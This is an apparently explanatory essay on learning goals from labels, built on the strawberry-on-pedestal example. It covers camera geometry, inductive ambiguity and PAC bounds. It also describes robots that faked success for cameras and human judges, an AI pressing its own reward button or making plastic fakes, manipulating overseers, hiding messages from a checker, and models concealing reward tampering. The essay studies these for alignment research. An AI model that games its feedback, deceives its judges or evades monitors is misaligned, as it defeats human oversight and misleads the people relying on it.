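Even a question as simple as whether the strawberry is at the pedestal or half a metre in front of it has no answer in a single image. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, light travels in straight lines through one point. An object of width *W* at distance *Z* then spans

*s* = *f* *W* / *Z*

pixels, where *f* is the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose *f* is 800. A strawberry 3 cm wide at a distance of 0.5 m spans 800 × 0.03 / 0.5 = 48 pixels. A model strawberry 6 cm wide at 1 m also spans 48 pixels. If the pedestal is 1 m away, the image may show a giant imitation on the pedestal or an ordinary strawberry dangling halfway to it.

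Knowing the size of strawberries helps a little. If they are between 2 and 5 cm wide, then one that spans 48 pixels is between about 33 and 83 cm away. That would rule out the pedestal, but it assumes the object is a strawberry, which is often what the AI is trying to find out.

A second camera removes the ambiguity. Let it sit 10 cm to the side of the first and point the same way. An object then appears at different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is

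*d* = *f* *B* / *Z*

where *B* is the distance between the cameras. At 0.5 m the disparity is 160 pixels, and at 1 m it is 80, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Precision is another matter. If the true disparity is 80 pixels and the system measures 79, it will place the object at about 1.013 m, an error of about 1.25 cm. The error per pixel grows with the square of the distance, from about 3 mm at half a metre to 5 cm at two metres.

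If the cameras look straight down at the hovering strawberry from a metre above, a 1 cm gap between fruit and pedestal is smaller than the error from one pixel. From the side at the same distance, the gap spans 8 pixels and is easy to see, but it is hard to tell whether the fruit is above the pedestal or in front of it. A second camera may therefore be most useful far from the first.

The calculation also assumes that the system has matched the same point in both images. This is hard on a blank white pedestal and easy to get wrong on a strawberry, because the seeds look similar. The cameras must stay aligned too, since with these numbers, turning one by about 0.07 degrees shifts its image by a pixel.

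### Two robots that exploited the viewpoint

In a comment on Arbital's list of open problems, Christiano recounts a story he heard from Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher. Her team was working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the goal from demonstrations. They demonstrated a task, which Christiano thought was putting a block into a slot, and trained the robot to recognise success. They then trained it to produce what it recognised as success. The robot put the block far from the slot, in a position where it appeared to be in the slot in the camera images.

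Christiano believed that the researchers solved the problem by adding the positions of the robot's joints to its inputs. His account is second-hand and hedged, but the remedy makes sense because the lengths of an arm's segments and the angles of its joints determine where its hand is, whatever the camera shows, and a block in the robot's grip is where the hand is. Joint positions are much less useful for locating an object once the robot has let go, so detecting a strawberry that rolls off the pedestal a second later would require some other check.

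In the other case, the robot fooled people. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short video clips of an AI's behaviour and chooses the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the AI to score well on it, and shows the person more pairs where it is most uncertain. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

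Neither robot needed any notion of deceiving a camera. In each case something that looked right from one viewpoint earned the same reward as the real thing, and training found it. The remedies differ in whom they helped, since the joint positions gave the robot better evidence and the white lines gave it to the human judges. User2 is in the same position as those judges if she watches the pedestal through a single fixed camera. Christiano himself said that the block example doesn't show the full difficulty, and both remedies dealt with a trick that the researchers had already noticed. (A more capable AI might fool every sensor at once.)

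### Can vision-language models judge depth?

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, could in principle replace both User2 and the trained success detector if asked whether the strawberry is on the pedestal. Their answers might depend on the objects' actual depth or on two rules of thumb, that larger objects are nearer and that objects higher in the picture are further away.

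Both rules work for objects of similar size standing on a floor, but they can fail when one object is on a pedestal. Suppose the webcam is 1 m above the floor and looks straight ahead, with the same focal length as before. A strawberry on an 80 cm pedestal 1 m away is 20 cm below the lens, so it appears 160 pixels below the centre of the image and spans 24 pixels. A 10 cm wide cup on the floor 2 m away appears 400 pixels below the centre and spans 40 pixels. The cup is lower and larger in the image, so both rules wrongly imply that it is nearer.

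*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of eleven models from five families on cases of this sort. Some were computer-generated scenes in which size and height in the picture had no connection with depth. Others were real photographs with sensor-measured depths, which the researchers selected because the two cues gave the wrong answer. Performance fell sharply when the cues conflicted with the true depth, and the models' answers followed the cues. Larger models and one fine-tuned for spatial reasoning had the same weakness. The researchers also found that the models' internal visual representations contained the correct depth order during the same computation that produced the wrong answer, which suggests that the fault may be easier to repair than an inability to see depth. *CueClash* (2026) similarly describes frontier models as judging three-dimensional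 relations "close to the picture plane".

These results are a reason to be cautious about good scores on older tests. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes several of them. BLINK has 3,807 multiple-choice questions built from 14 existing computer-vision datasets, and some require choosing the closer of two marked points. CV-Bench also reuses standard image collections. In everyday photographs, the nearer object is often larger and lower in the frame, so a model can score well without using depth. EmbSpatial-Bench is closer to the pedestal task in one respect. Its designers thought earlier tests focused too much on where objects are relative to one another and too little on where they are relative to the agent that has to act. An AI looking for the pedestal in front of its own webcam needs to know where the pedestal is relative to itself.

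A model that relies on cues would be unreliable as the only check on a scene that a robot had arranged for the camera. The robot in Finn's story had found a way to arrange the scene for its own success detector.

### Keeping track of one pedestal

To pursue *G*₂ after someone has moved the camera, the AI must work out where the original pedestal now is. Robots usually do this by building a map while estimating their own position in it, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping. A visual version picks out distinctive points, matches them from one image to the next, and looks for the camera positions *C*ᵢ and point positions *P*ⱼ that minimise

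Σ ‖*x*ᵢⱼ − π(*C*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)‖²

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is where point *j* appears in image *i*, and π(*C*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ) is where the map predicts that it should appear.

If the matches are right, the lens is known, the scene stays still and the camera has moved enough, the best solution gives the shape of the room but, with a single camera, not its size. Doubling every distance, including the distances the camera has travelled, leaves all the images unchanged, just as with the two strawberries that spanned 48 pixels. A second camera at a known separation or any object of known length fixes the scale. A program isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and small errors add up over a long journey until the robot recognises a place it has been before and corrects the map.

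Pose estimation determines only where a known object is and which way it faces. Given a three-dimensional model of the pedestal and the locations of some of its points in the image, a program can calculate the pedestal's position relative to the camera. Three points can leave up to four possible answers, and a fourth point usually narrows them to one. The calculation assumes that the model's dimensions are correct, so if someone replaces the pedestal with a half-size replica at half the distance, the program will report the original pedestal in its original place. Learned systems that estimate pose directly from an image can handle more clutter, but they don't guarantee that their estimates are close.

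All these methods recognise the pedestal by its appearance and position, whereas *G*₂ requires it to be the same object as before. This difference usually doesn't matter, because pedestals are heavy and people rarely move them. But if someone swaps two identical pedestals while the camera is off, the new images will still match the old map, and the AI will put its strawberry on the wrong one.

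## Image, strawberry or button press: which cause of the label becomes the goal

An AI could know what strawberries are and which pedestal the users mean, and still be working only to get a button pressed. User2's label is the last event in Arbital's causal chain, and the earlier events separate the training cases about equally well. Written out, the chain is:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it in → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 believes it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

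The strawberry on the pedestal directly causes the webcam image, but the image does not cause User2's button press. She watches the scene herself and would still press the button if the webcam were unplugged. An AI that has learned about all of this could take any part of it as its goal, and most of the choices are bad.

| What the AI takes as its goal | How it could succeed without doing what the users want |
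|---|---|
| Something from a strawberry farm is on the pedestal | Fetch a strawberry leaf |
| The webcam image shows a strawberry on the pedestal | Hold a photograph in front of the lens |
| User2 believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal | Make a convincing plastic one, or alter User2's brain |
| The button goes down | Build a small robot to press it |

### Sensory goals and environmental goals

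Goals about the webcam image or the signal the AI receives when the button is pressed are sensory goals, while a goal about the strawberry is environmental. But User2's belief is also part of the world outside the sensors, so an environmental goal could be about that belief instead of the strawberry. Giving the AI an environmental goal therefore rules out fooling the webcam with a photograph, but not fooling User2 with a plastic strawberry.

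The photograph is the easier problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss it in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with the example of an AI that should make sure someone gets lunch. Its trainers place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and a person presses a button whenever there is food in the room. Suppose the AI can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. The training data fit the goal of producing such scale and camera readings just as well as the goal of putting food in the room.

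The trainers could add more sensors, each of which would rule out some fakes. Extra information similarly stopped Chelsea Finn's robot from faking its block placement. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding sensors will work for highly capable systems, because a plan that fools all the sensors at once would still score as well as a real lunch. They would prefer an AI that, if it found such a plan, would give it a low score.

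One proposal for building such an AI comes from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this isn't what people want. Dewey's alternative is an observation-utility agent. If *h* is a possible history of the AI's actions and observations, the two designs choose actions that maximise different things:

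- reinforcement learner: the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + …, where the *r*'s are the rewards it will receive
- observation-utility agent: the expected value of *U*(*h*), where *U* is a utility function it already has

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, explains why the difference between a reinforcement learner and an observation-utility agent matters. The reinforcement learner predicts what its reward system will output, so it rates a plan to rewire that system highly. The observation-utility agent evaluates the same plan with its current utility function, *U*. It foresees that it would rewire itself and the pedestal would stay empty, so it gives the plan a low score if *U* is about strawberries.

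The proposal removes the incentive to tamper with *U*, but the designers still have to get *U* right. Taylor and colleagues list what they would need to learn a utility function over states of the world: a format for describing those states, a prior probability for each possible utility function, and a rule that connects utility functions with what the AI observes. Taylor and colleagues call this a good general framework and expect filling it in to take significant research.

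They also sketch a way to start from a single good case. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the AI watches, and the AI notes the state *s*₀ of its world model at that moment. Its goal is to bring about a state similar to *s*₀. It measures similarity with a function φ that condenses the very long description of a state into a few numbers. The smaller the distance ‖φ(*s*) − φ(*s*₀)‖, the higher the utility of state *s*.

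The difficulty is finding a φ that separates real sandwiches from fakes. In state A, there is a sandwich in the room. In state B, the AI has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The current readings are the same in both states, but if the AI moved the camera in state B, it would see that the sandwich was printed on paper. A φ that helps predict what the AI would observe after various actions should therefore put the two states far apart.

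That doesn't help with a delusion box. In state C, the AI has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a virtual world, which it has programmed to respond to every action as a room with a sandwich would. No later observation can distinguish C from A. Taylor and colleagues suggest taking the past into account. Just before the AI entered the virtual world, it could perhaps still have backed out and seen that there was no sandwich, so φ should place that earlier state far from A. If φ can change only a little from one moment to the next, C must also be far from A. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and φ moves at most 1 unit per step, then C, one step later, is at least 9 units from A. The guarantee would presumably weaken if the AI could enter the virtual world over many small steps. Taylor and colleagues say the idea still needs to be formalised and tested.

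They add that putting a sandwich in a room is probably easier than programming a virtual world, so an AI would be more likely to resort to a virtual world when the task is very hard. Strawberries are also easy to get, so an AI with entirely the wrong goal might buy one at the supermarket as the easiest way to get the button pressed, and the users wouldn't know anything was wrong.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed a test in which cheating is possible. He called it a toy version of the problem, though still a pretty difficult one. Researchers would have to exhibit an algorithm that

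- (a) has a causal model of its environment,
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including its own sense data,
- (c) can learn a goal concept and pursue it,
- (d) could spoof its senses or make fake objects, and
- (e) pursues only the environmental version of the goal, even when it has the option of spoofing.

Arbital adds some features to test whether the AI has confused the strawberry with User2's reaction to it. A simulated User2 should sometimes make systematic mistakes, and the AI should be able to press the labelling button itself. New patterns in User2's behaviour, or new ways to access the button, might appear only after training, to imitate an AI becoming more capable.

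### The pointing-finger argument

Arbital calls the harder problem "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". The users are pointing at the strawberry, and the finger is User2's judgement together with her hand on the button. The argument that a capable AI would learn the finger has four premises:

1. The strawberry affects the label only through User2's belief and the button.
2. If one thing affects an outcome only through an intermediate link, the link predicts the outcome at least as well as the thing does.
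3. The AI understands User2 and the button well enough to form concepts of them.
4. Training selects the concept that best predicts the labels, and this concept becomes the AI's goal.

The users have arranged things so that the strawberry has no other route to the label. The claim about prediction is then a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let *S* be whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, *B* whether User2 believes there is, and *Y* the label. Let *I*(*S*; *Y*) be the information, in bits, that *S* provides about *Y*. If *S* affects *Y* only through *B*, then

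*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*)

User2's belief reflects whatever influence the strawberry had on her, along with everything else that influenced her. If her belief always matches the facts, the two sides are equal.

In Arbital's example of a mismatch, User2 slips on a banana peel and her finger hits the button, so a scarf goes into the training data as a strawberry. Neither strawberries nor User2's beliefs explain this label. An AI trying to predict the labels as accurately as possible would have to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

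The theorem doesn't rank the webcam image, because the image isn't on the path to the button. But a plastic fruit good enough to fool User2 will probably fool the webcam too. The concept "looks like a strawberry in the image" might predict her mistakes about as well as a theory of her psychology would, so her mistakes could also favour the sensory goal.

The AI has to infer what User2 believes, so the concept of her belief helps it predict her labels only if it can tell which fakes will fool her. An early system that can't do this would treat her mistakes as noise, and the concept "strawberry" would predict her labels just as well. Arbital warns that this could become a "context disaster", in which a design works during development and fails once the AI is more capable. Here the failure would begin when the AI learned enough about User2 to anticipate her mistakes.

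The last premise is probably the weakest. Most learning methods favour simplicity as well as accuracy, and designers don't have to use the best predictor of the labels as the goal. The effect of favouring simplicity can at least be calculated.

### Accuracy against simplicity

We can measure both simplicity and accuracy by the length of a message that first describes a concept and then lists whatever the concept fails to predict about the labels. A simpler concept shortens the description, and a more accurate one shortens the list. The learner chooses the concept with the shortest total message, a rule statisticians call minimum description length.

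In an illustrative example, User2 labels 1,000 cases and gets all of them right except 10 plastic fruits, which she takes for strawberries. Under the concept "strawberry" with a 1% rate of random error, each correct label takes log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits and each wrong one takes log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.64 bits, for a total of 990 × 0.0145 + 10 × 6.64, or about 81 bits. The concept "what User2 takes for a strawberry" predicts every label, so the labels need no bits. It gives the shorter message if describing it takes less than 81 bits more than describing "strawberry" with the error rate.

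Eighty-one bits is about ten characters of ordinary text, far too little to describe a theory of User2's eyesight and judgement. But an AI that deals with people may already have such a theory, in which case it only needs to refer to it. Picking out one item from a million takes about 20 bits.

| Labelled cases | User2's mistakes | Advantage of "what User2 takes for a strawberry", before counting its complexity |
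|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 81 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 | 808 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 bits |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits |

Collecting more data of the same quality makes the problem worse. Suppose the concept about User2 is 100 bits more complex than "strawberry", and the learner halves a concept's prior odds for every additional bit. After 1,000 cases, the odds still favour "strawberry" by about 500,000 to 1. After 10,000, they favour the concept about User2 by about 2^708 to 1. The users would do better to cut open the fruits in the first 1,000 cases and correct the labels.

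With perfect labels, the strawberry and User2's opinion of it fit equally well, so the simpler concept is preferable, and that may well be the strawberry. The button is a more serious rival because it also fits every label and "the button is down" is a very simple concept. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the same point about rewards. If people reward an AI to show that something in the world has pleased them, it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

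Negative examples don't stop the AI from learning the label itself as its goal either. In Demski's essay, the task is to build bridges. An AI that judges success by its camera might play itself a video of a bridge going up, so its trainers can put a television in front of the camera and label that case negative. They can't foresee every such trick, but an AI whose goal is a concept over its world model should reject even new ones because no bridge is there. That still leaves the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building", which always fits the examples at least as well as the intended concept. To refute it, the trainers would have to produce a case they had labelled both positive and negative.

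User2's mistakes favour the button press over the strawberry as the learned goal, and even perfect labels would not decide between them. Any advantage for the strawberry must therefore come from something other than the labels, such as the learner's preference for certain kinds of concept.

### Why the AI's own experiments favour the button

A learner that can't decide between two concepts would normally look for a case that they would label differently. An AI that is unsure whether its goal is a strawberry or a pressed button could press the button while the pedestal is empty, and the label would be positive. That label would have a 1 in 100 chance if the right concept is "strawberry" with 1% random error, and would be certain if it is "whatever presses the button". Each press therefore gives about 6.6 bits of evidence for the button, and thirteen presses outweigh the 81 bits from all of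 User2's mistakes. The presses are also evidence against "what User2 takes for a strawberry", since she could see that the pedestal was empty.

Arbital describes a similar result with plastic strawberries. If an AI that can make a convincing plastic strawberry presents one to test whether it counts, User2 presses the button and the AI concludes that it does. Adding a third user, User3, with an override button wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI could model and manipulate User3 too.

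The AI's reasoning about what causes positive labels is sound. But the labels carried information about the users' wishes only while User2 was free to give them, and the AI's experiment interfered with that freedom.

One response is to change how feedback reaches the AI. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses agents whose observed rewards can differ from the true ones. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees only the reward of its current state, so if it has seized the button, its only evidence about whether that was good comes from the button it now controls. With decoupled feedback, as the paper calls it, the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. If it receives reports on whether seizing the button is good in three different states, and at most one of those states gives false reports, then at least two reports are correct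 and the agent can go with the majority.

The method depends on a limit to how much of the feedback is corrupt. Without that limit, the paper's general impossibility result applies to decoupled feedback too. One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns values from stories and finds a state in which all the stories are about its own greatness. Decoupling also seems better suited to the problem of a seized button than to that of a plastic strawberry, because if the plastic strawberry would fool User2 in any room, asking about it from three different rooms produces three wrong answers.

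### Keeping User2 out of the concept

Arbital's more specialised remedy restricts which concepts the AI may learn. The learning algorithm would search for a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and reject any relation that passed through the AI's model of User2 or through force on the button. The designers might be able to do this by banning concepts that are too complicated or too far down the causal chain.

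The ban works well against the small robot, because pressing the button isn't a property of the object on the pedestal, but it works less well against the plastic strawberry. Suppose User2's belief depends only on the object *o* in front of her, so that *B* = *g*(*o*), where *g* represents her eyesight and judgement. The AI can then define a property that an object has whenever *g*(*o*) = 1. The definition might be a long list of conditions on shape, colour and gloss that doesn't mention User2, and a good plastic strawberry would meet all of them.

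Yudkowsky's main worry about the remedy is that an AI could reason about properties of the object so complicated that they contain an implicit model of User2's psychology. He considers this a case of the "nearest unblocked" problem, in which designers rule out one bad solution and the AI settles on the most similar one that they haven't ruled out. The disguised concept could also appear only after training, once the AI was capable enough to gain from it.

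He doesn't think the problem is hopeless and lists several things that might help. The algorithm might detect when the description of the fruit starts to include facts that belong in the description of User2. Strong rules could force everything the AI infers about User2 into one part of its model. The model might also be coarse enough that the designers would notice a theory of psychology inside the description of a fruit. Finally, once the AI has learned the strawberry concept well enough, the designers could keep the concept from becoming more complex.

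This cap on complexity is the easiest of these to state, but what it excludes depends on the AI's vocabulary. Under a 500-bit cap, for example, a concept that includes User2's psychology may be too long at first but could fit later if the AI acquired a short internal term for "convincing to people". The designers could also freeze the vocabulary, but then nothing the AI later learned about fruit could improve its strawberry concept.

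The Alignment Research Center suggests choosing a link by its position in the causal structure. In its game-of-life example, the scientists could define a glider as the latest common cause of the two sensors' firing. If the webcam and the button are the two sensors, their latest common cause is the object on the pedestal. The farm is also a common cause, but an earlier one, and User2's belief causes the press but not the image. This is probably the neatest way to separate the strawberry from its causes and effects, though a plastic strawberry would have the same position in the chain. The Center would exclude the plastic one on the same grounds as the atomic copy, and is not sure that picking out the latest common cause will work.

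### Asking in words

Since data from real trials tend to favour the button press as the goal, Arbital suggests that the AI describe the competing concepts to the users and ask which one they meant. The AI could also describe a hypothetical case from several viewpoints, in enough detail for the users to see what was happening. User2 might mistake a plastic strawberry on the pedestal for a real one, but could still answer the question "Would a plastic strawberry that fooled you be all right?"

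Demski proposes asking about imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. For example, the AI might describe a strawberry on a pedestal on an uninhabited island, with no camera or button, and ask whether it is an instance of the goal. User2 would say yes, which counts against the goal being "what people labelled as a strawberry on a pedestal", because nobody on the island labelled it. Ordinary training cases can't provide this evidence because they all have labels.

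For this to work, the AI has to explain its concepts in terms that people understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own. A concept inside the AI might have no good translation. The descriptions also have to be honest, and Anthropic, an AI developer, reports that models that tamper with their own rewards don't always tell the user and sometimes try to hide it. The AI's wording of a question also affects User2's answer, so an AI that only wanted a certain answer could look for the wording most likely to produce it.

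### Learning everything, with a stronger judge

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky's starting point. In the comments on Arbital's list of open problems, he says he would rather turn almost all of them into ordinary learning problems. For example, if a plan has huge side effects, a person rejects it, and the AI learns to avoid such plans. Researchers can then find out empirically which parts are hard, and vague philosophical issues become precise technical ones. He adds that hand-coded solutions have a worse record in AI than learned ones, and that future researchers will have better learning systems, so researchers today should concentrate on what learning can't solve.

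In his reply, Yudkowsky mostly questioned whether the evidence would arrive in time. If simple systems misbehave, Christiano can say more predictive power will fix it, and if toy models learn the concept perfectly, Yudkowsky can say the test cases were too much like the training cases. Each might be right, but neither result would show what a far more capable AI would do. Yudkowsky did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

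Calling it a learning problem doesn't by itself answer the pointing-finger argument, which is about what an AI learns from labels. Christiano answers that argument with the inspection he proposed for burritos, in which a judge's verdict defines success. The finger then defines the goal, and the important question is how good the judge is.

Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that would recognise even poisons its builders had never heard of. Christiano (2016) replied that it depends on how powerful the judge must be. He agreed that an extremely powerful judge would be hard to build, but thought that one modestly more powerful than the AI would probably be enough. Such a judge may be practical because it doesn't have to examine everything. If it evaluates 1% of the AI's work and uses 50 times the AI's resources each time, judging takes half the resources that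 the work does.

He would also have the judge evaluate each step of a plan before the AI carries it out. This matters to the argument about experiments because the judge can reject a proposal to send a robot to the button before the robot presses it. A plan to mould a strawberry out of plastic is also much easier to judge than the finished object seen from across a room. The judge can also examine the computation that produced the plan and change the AI's training to make that computation easier to understand.

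A judge may miss things even if it is more intelligent than the system it judges. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a novel-writing system that could be much less intelligent than its human judge and still copy a novel without her detecting it, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to discover. In another example, one system draws pictures of cats and a second checks them for secret messages. If the first encrypts its messages and hides them in the least significant bits of the image, which would look random anyway, the second can't find them without the key, however intelligent it is.

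Christiano accepted that the AI might exploit an idea that doesn't occur to the judge, even though the judge is more capable overall. He thought that access to the AI's computation would probably let the judge win, but he called this possibility the biggest open problem for his approach. The judge's work looks manageable when the task is to get a single strawberry. A trip to the supermarket is a short plan, and the judge should notice if a plan involves a mould and red paint.

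### Experiments on parts of the toy test

Some researchers have built environments in which an AI can interfere with its own feedback. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) present one such platform, which they hope can serve as a "unit test" for incentives to tamper. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't affect, but REALab stores the feedback in the simulated world itself.

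*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a set-up in which the feedback is a number, represented by the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the feedback for the next step, and moving the other corrupts it for every later step. This gives the agent the opportunity to cheat that Yudkowsky's test requires. But the designers write the feedback function, so the set-up mainly tests whether an agent tampers. The agent doesn't have to work out from labelled examples which cause of its observations people had in mind.

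A later study, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), covers the recognition side with four text datasets in which several measurements are usually, but not always, correct. In one dataset, each item is a short computer program about a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each take a few actions, and the program then measures the vault's maximum shine and hardness and checks whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". Sometimes all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness remains, and other code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description.

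The researchers start with a language model trained to predict the measurements and try to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They have 5,000 trusted cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted cases, in which all three measurements are wrongly positive 10% of the time. They don't label these false positives for the detector. Its score is the probability that it rates a random real diamond above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5.

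One of their techniques uses disagreements between measurements. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, something odd has probably happened, and the researchers train a detector to recognise the model's internal state in such cases. They then apply the detector to cases where all the measurements agree. In the pedestal example, it would learn to recognise tampering from clumsy fakes that look right on camera but have the wrong weight on the scale, in the hope of also catching a fake that passes both checks.

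Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. According to the paper's text, none of them comes close to a detector trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four do. A second collection consists of stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive an auditor. The disagreement technique did best there but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. On a third collection, where the task was to distinguish correct code from code that merely passed its tests, the special techniques did worse than the baselines.

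These results suggest that a model trained only on measurements can help distinguish the real thing from a good fake, but not reliably. But Roger and colleagues put the tampering into the data by hand rather than training an AI to do it, and none of their models had to choose between protecting a diamond and faking the measurements.

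## How far examples can fix the boundary of a concept

Suppose the designers have solved the problem of User2's button, so that the AI takes every label to be about the object on the pedestal, and that the AI can examine the object itself and not just an image. It still has to decide which new objects count as strawberries from a limited number of labelled ones.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a number game. One player has a concept in mind, and the other asks whether particular numbers belong to it, one at a time. So far, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. These answers fit the obvious guess, "odd numbers", but they fit "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" just as well. They also fit "numbers that leave a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8", which few people would think of.

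If the game uses only the whole numbers from 1 to 100, any set of those numbers is a possible concept. The seven answers leave 93 numbers open, so 2^93 concepts fit, or about 10^28. Exactly half of them include any given number the player hasn't asked about. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would therefore give 9 a 50% chance of belonging to the concept. Even after asking about 99 of the numbers, it would still give the last one a 50% chance.

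Learning from examples is possible only because learners favour some concepts before they see any data, a preference known as inductive bias. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky considers days that vary by three kinds of sky and two values each for temperature, humidity and wind. This gives 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible concepts of a good day for tennis. If a concept can only require particular values for some attributes and ignore the rest, as "warm and humid" does, there are only 109. Seven examples could be enough to find the right one if each halves the number remaining. But a learner limited to these concepts could never learn "sunny or warm", because it has no way to express it.

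### Grue

A natural bias is to prefer simple concepts, but what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) illustrates this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both the prediction that emeralds first examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be grue, and therefore blue.

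Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it inherently more complicated than "green", because which words need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before the date, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

The number game has concepts like this too. A number is "nodd" if it is odd and no greater than 30, or even and greater than 30. All seven answers fit "nodd", and a person who thought in these terms would have to define "odd" as "nodd up to 30, and not nodd above 30". For the pedestal, a similar concept would be "a real strawberry during training, and a plastic one afterwards". Collecting more training data doesn't help, since this concept matches "strawberry" on all of it.

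Goodman's solution was that people are entitled to rely on "green" because it is entrenched, meaning they have used it in many past predictions. An AI that starts with only camera data has no such history, so its designers have to supply the preference for "green" over "grue", by teaching it human language or by choosing which concepts it can express. Few people expect an AI to settle on "grue" itself, but the case shows that examples alone can't fix a concept's boundary, however many there are.

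### The tank parable

Machine learning has a parable about rival concepts. In the version that Taylor and colleagues retell, the US Army trains a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They find that all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network has learned to measure brightness.

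The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which disagree about whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. The story likely began when Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether something like this might be going on. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

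The parable illustrates inductive ambiguity, in which several reasonably simple concepts fit the examples but disagree on new cases. A person who noticed that both tanks and sunshine fit the labels could ask which one the researchers meant. Arbital distinguishes this question from the usual kind in machine learning, which helps a learner find the exact edge of a concept it already has. For example, a network that had learned to detect brightness might show its users grey rectangles of various shades. The users, not knowing why they were being shown rectangles, would say that none of them are tanks, and the network would learn to require very bright sunshine for a tank.

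A player of the number game could make the same mistake. If she assumes the concept is "odd numbers up to some limit", she might ask about 35, 25 and 21 to find the limit. She would get three negative answers and never think to ask about 9, though the answer would show whether the numbers have to be prime.

To find rival concepts, Arbital suggests preventing the algorithm from using the concept it has learned and seeing whether it can learn a substantially different one. It also suggests generating random instances of the learned concept and checking whether they look different from the real examples. For instance, the chance that four random odd numbers between 1 and 100 are all below 20 is only (10/50)^4, or 1 in 625. So if someone had picked the four positive examples, which are all below 20, at random from the concept, the learner would have good reason to suspect that "odd numbers" leaves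 something out.

One reader of the article objected that a moderately sophisticated AI could already predict how people would react to two proposed classifications of a new picture, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about asking. Another reader agreed that an AI could use its earlier learning this way, but added that it also has to learn what a "user" is from examples, and can't consult users' preferences about ambiguity until it has.

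### Learning that is probably approximately correct

If the designers can limit the AI to a finite list of hypotheses, learning theory can tell them how many examples they need. The classic guarantee is that a learner will be "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let *H* be the list of hypotheses, ε the error rate the designers will tolerate, and δ the probability they will accept of ending up with a worse one. *Lecture-06*, a handout from a course on learning theory, gives the sufficient number of examples as

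*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

A hypothesis that is wrong in more than 1% of cases has less than a 0.99^*m* chance of fitting *m* random examples. With 2^20 hypotheses, or about a million, the chance that at least one such hypothesis fits them all is less than 2^20 × 0.99^*m*. Bringing this down to 1 in 1,000 takes (ln(2^20) + ln(1,000))/0.01, or about 2,080 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 69 more.

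The guarantee assumes that one of the hypotheses is right and that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. The 1% error rate is an average over that distribution. If User1 draws objects at random from a supermarket that sells no plastic fruit, a concept that accepts every plastic strawberry can have an error rate of zero. The guarantee from the 2,080 examples holds for an AI that buys its strawberry in the same supermarket, but not for one that makes its own objects, because those come from a different distribution.

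### Knowing what it knows

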